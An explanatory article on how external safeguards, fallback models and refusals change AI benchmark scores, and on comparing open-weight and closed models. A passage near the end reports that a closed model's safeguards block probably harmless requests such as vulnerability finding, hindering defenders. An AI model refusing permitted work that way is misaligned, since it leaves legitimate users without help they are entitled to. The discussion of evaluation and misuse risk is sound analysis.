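Safeguards outside the model can also change how capable it appears. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators dealt with Fable 5's safeguards. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8, an older model used as a fallback, answered about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and it included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, but at 55.6% when it counted every refusal as a failure, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index fell by only 0.2 points, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

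These choices affect the gap between open-weight and closed models. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, and noted that Fable 5's score included its fallback. Fable 5 passed 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. If it would have scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, the fallback lowered its overall score by about 1.6 points (0.08 × 20). The real effect could be smaller or larger, but the gap between the models could be noticeably wider than the two-point gap between the products.

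Other layers can prevent a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, would not run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. At first, Anthropic also hid the safeguards concerning the development of advanced AI models. Willison quotes the company's later admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff". While those safeguards were hidden, an evaluator could not reliably tell whether a poor answer was due to them or to the model's limits.

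### Should evaluators compare models or systems?

Some people want to compare models alone because nobody can recall released weights. CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because it tested the models with their trained refusals in place. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, contrasts a "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless openly diffused frontier". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

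If a capable attacker can remove a model's refusals, the attacker is limited mainly by what the model can do. GLM-5.2's good results against public jailbreaks would then matter much less than its score on ExploitBench.

Others prefer to compare whole systems, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company that can add classifiers to protect them. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, had open weights. This shows heavy hosted use, but OpenRouter's data don't show how many people run models themselves. Hosts also may not add classifiers. An attacker needs only one host without them, so the average user's protection is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse.

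Open weights also help defenders and researchers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. AISI lists benefits including private hosting, a stable model that no provider can withdraw, and safety research that needs access to the weights, some of which is AISI's own. Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. Anthropic, for example, deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as well as ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities. It gives selected organisations wider access, but others have to wait or use another model.

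The size of the current danger is disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, failed to gain full control of the target in any ExploitBench task. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weak evidence about later models. The parties also have commercial interests, since Brockman's and Clark's companies sell closed models and Hugging Face's business depends on open ones.

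Which safeguards to include in an evaluation depends on its purpose. A company choosing between two hosted services should compare them with all their safeguards on. A developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that some users will run the model without any safeguards. An evaluator testing whether closed laboratories have better safety training should compare models with their trained refusals intact and the safeguards outside the model off. CAISI did not make this comparison in its safety tests.

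Safeguards outside a closed model can also stop protecting people once an open-weight model is equally capable. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, blocking a closed model's hacking skills would give defenders about that long to prepare. AISI does not assume that open-weight developers will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.
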